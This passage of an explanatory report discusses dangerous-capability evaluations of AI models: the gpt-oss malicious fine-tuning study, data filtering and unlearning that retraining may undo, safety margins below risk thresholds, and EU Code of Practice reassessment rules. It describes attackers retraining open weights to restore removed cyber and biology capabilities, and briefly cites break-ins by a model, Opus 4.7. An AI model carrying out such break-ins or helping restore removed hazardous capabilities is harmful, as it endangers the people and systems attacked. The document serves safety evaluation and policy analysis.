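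Retraining barely changed the model's cyber performance. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version could complete a practice network without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon, and had little to do with security. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

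OpenAI used these results to judge whether an attacker could bring the model up to High capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

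The comparison with other open models was conservative in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models. They therefore probably underestimated those models' worst case and made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. But they warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any developer taking a large step.

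Their estimate of the worst case does not include retraining gpt-oss on the hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. The filtering cut the amount of text in several biology datasets roughly in half. It seems to have achieved little, because gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without such a cut. The researchers suggest that restoring the filtered documents might have raised the scores further. The omission matters for claims of removal because this is the most relevant kind of retraining for a model with filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues used it in their experiments, and an attacker could at least attempt it with publicly available papers.

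Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model could do. The study's other limitations also suggest this, since the training sets were small, with no examples of previously unknown weaknesses in real software, and the scaffolds were simple.

The decision to publish gpt-oss looks more questionable when compared with OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent a month earlier. OpenAI had described the agent's predecessors, which presumably included o3, as on the cusp of High capability, and had given the agent extra safeguards because it was slightly better. It then published the weights of gpt-oss, which could be retrained to about o3's level in SecureBio's tests. Both decisions fit OpenAI's framework, because the agent's browsing skills went beyond o3's and the retrained gpt-oss mostly did not exceed o3. But OpenAI could still change the agent after release, whereas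 it can never recall the weights of gpt-oss, which fell just below the threshold for extra safeguards.

### A margin below the threshold

Since tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, a model that scores just below a threshold may already be above it. Developers can allow for this by acting before the score reaches the threshold. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the EU's code as requiring risk tiers with built-in safety margins, and METR's (2025) template for company policies lists "appropriate safety margins" among the things an evaluation should have.

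The margin has to cover errors in the test and any improvement that people may get out of the model before its next test:

Needed margin = test error + expected gain from better methods before the next test.

In an invented example, the threshold is 60% and a model scores 45% on a test, but that score could be five points too low. Better tools and prompts add one point a month. If the developer retests every six months, the model's true level could reach 45 + 5 + 6 = 56% before the next test, which is still below the threshold, so the margin is wide enough. If the next test shows that the model is getting too close to the threshold, the developer can add filters, limit access or withdraw the model.

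For an open-weight model, the same margin runs out after ten months, and a later test can't help. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it. Wallace and colleagues describe this problem as a "lack of meaningful post-release interventions". Publishing the discovery that the capability has returned could even make matters worse by alerting attackers that the old copies are worth retraining. The remaining option is to make society harder to attack, and Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in such defences.

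The margin for an open release therefore has to cover every future improvement, which nobody can estimate with confidence. GPT-4 Turbo's gain from a better scaffold, for instance, was larger than any margin a developer would likely choose. A developer can reduce the problem by trying the strongest known methods before release, as OpenAI tried to, and then adding a generous allowance for what it hasn't thought of.

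### What official guidance requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed official rules on when to test again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. Developers can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. Anthropic lists the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the regimes its separate compliance policy covers.

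Signatories to the code commit to assessing a model throughout its life. They must complete a full assessment before the model first goes on the market. They also choose trigger points in advance and run quick, often automated tests whenever a model reaches one. A trigger can be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training, wider access for users, new tools or a larger computing budget for each task. After release, signatories monitor the model and take account of serious incidents. If the tests, monitoring or incidents reveal a problem, they must assess the model more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment.

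Reassessing a model when larger computing budgets become available is especially useful, because models in AISI's cyber tests did much better with them. A developer who relies on unlearning could also reassess the model after each new round of training, because training might bring the removed capability back.

Signatories also review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. The code's examples of such reasons include a safeguard that has become much less effective, a model whose capabilities have materially changed, and a serious incident or near miss with a *similar* model. By that standard, convincing evidence that a competitor's model has regained an unlearned capability could well be a reason for review.

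The code is strict about elicitation. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, summarises the relevant appendix. Signatories must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and match the abilities of likely attackers. The examples include better scaffolds, larger computing budgets and fine-tuning, which is the most important of these for testing a claim that a capability has been removed.

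The code also requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories must give those evaluators adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's internal activity. The code makes exceptions for developers who can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts and for models already shown to be as safe as comparable ones. The second exception needs careful use, because a developer could invoke it based on the kind of comparison Anthropic made between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

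Developers have to set their thresholds beforehand as well. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the code as requiring clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, with an explanation of how they guide decisions. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and report to it on the measures they have taken, so at least one outside body can compare a company's promises with its actions.

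The code's preamble endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely. It also encourages methods that reduce a specific risk while keeping beneficial abilities, such as lowering biological risk without unduly harming medical research. Unlearning and data filtering aim to do this, but developers who use them must still meet the same standard of evidence. A developer may use less than the state of the art only if it can conclusively rule out the risk with a simpler method. A low WMDP score alone would not rule it out.

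The American and British guidance is less formal. NIST's recommendation that proxy tasks be no harder than causing the real harm comes from a voluntary draft. AISI publishes methods and tests models, but it is not a regulator. Its practice of treating a score as a lower bound while performance is still rising would be useful in any company's rules.

### Four combinations of evidence

Most of these decisions depend on how a proxy compares with more direct evidence, such as a trial with people, a long realistic project or a real incident. Often there is no direct evidence, and a developer with a high proxy score takes precautions. Direct evidence can contradict a high score, but it can also contradict a low one, as the break-ins by Opus 4.7 did. The table gives the usual decision for each combination and the main way it can go wrong.

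| Proxy score | Direct evidence of danger | Usual decision | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release with ordinary safeguards and retest after changes | Both measures may miss the same hidden capability, and a small trial can miss a moderate effect |
| High | Low | Keep precautionary safeguards, but rate the model below its scores, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 | The direct evidence may be thin, out of date or the result of poor elicitation, and outsiders often can't check it |
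| Low | High | Go by the direct evidence, strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model, and replace the proxy | The evidence may arrive only after release, which is too late for an open-weight model |
| High | High | Treat the threshold as crossed, restrict access and keep the weights private | Safety depends on the safeguards and on preventing theft, and legitimate researchers may lose useful help |
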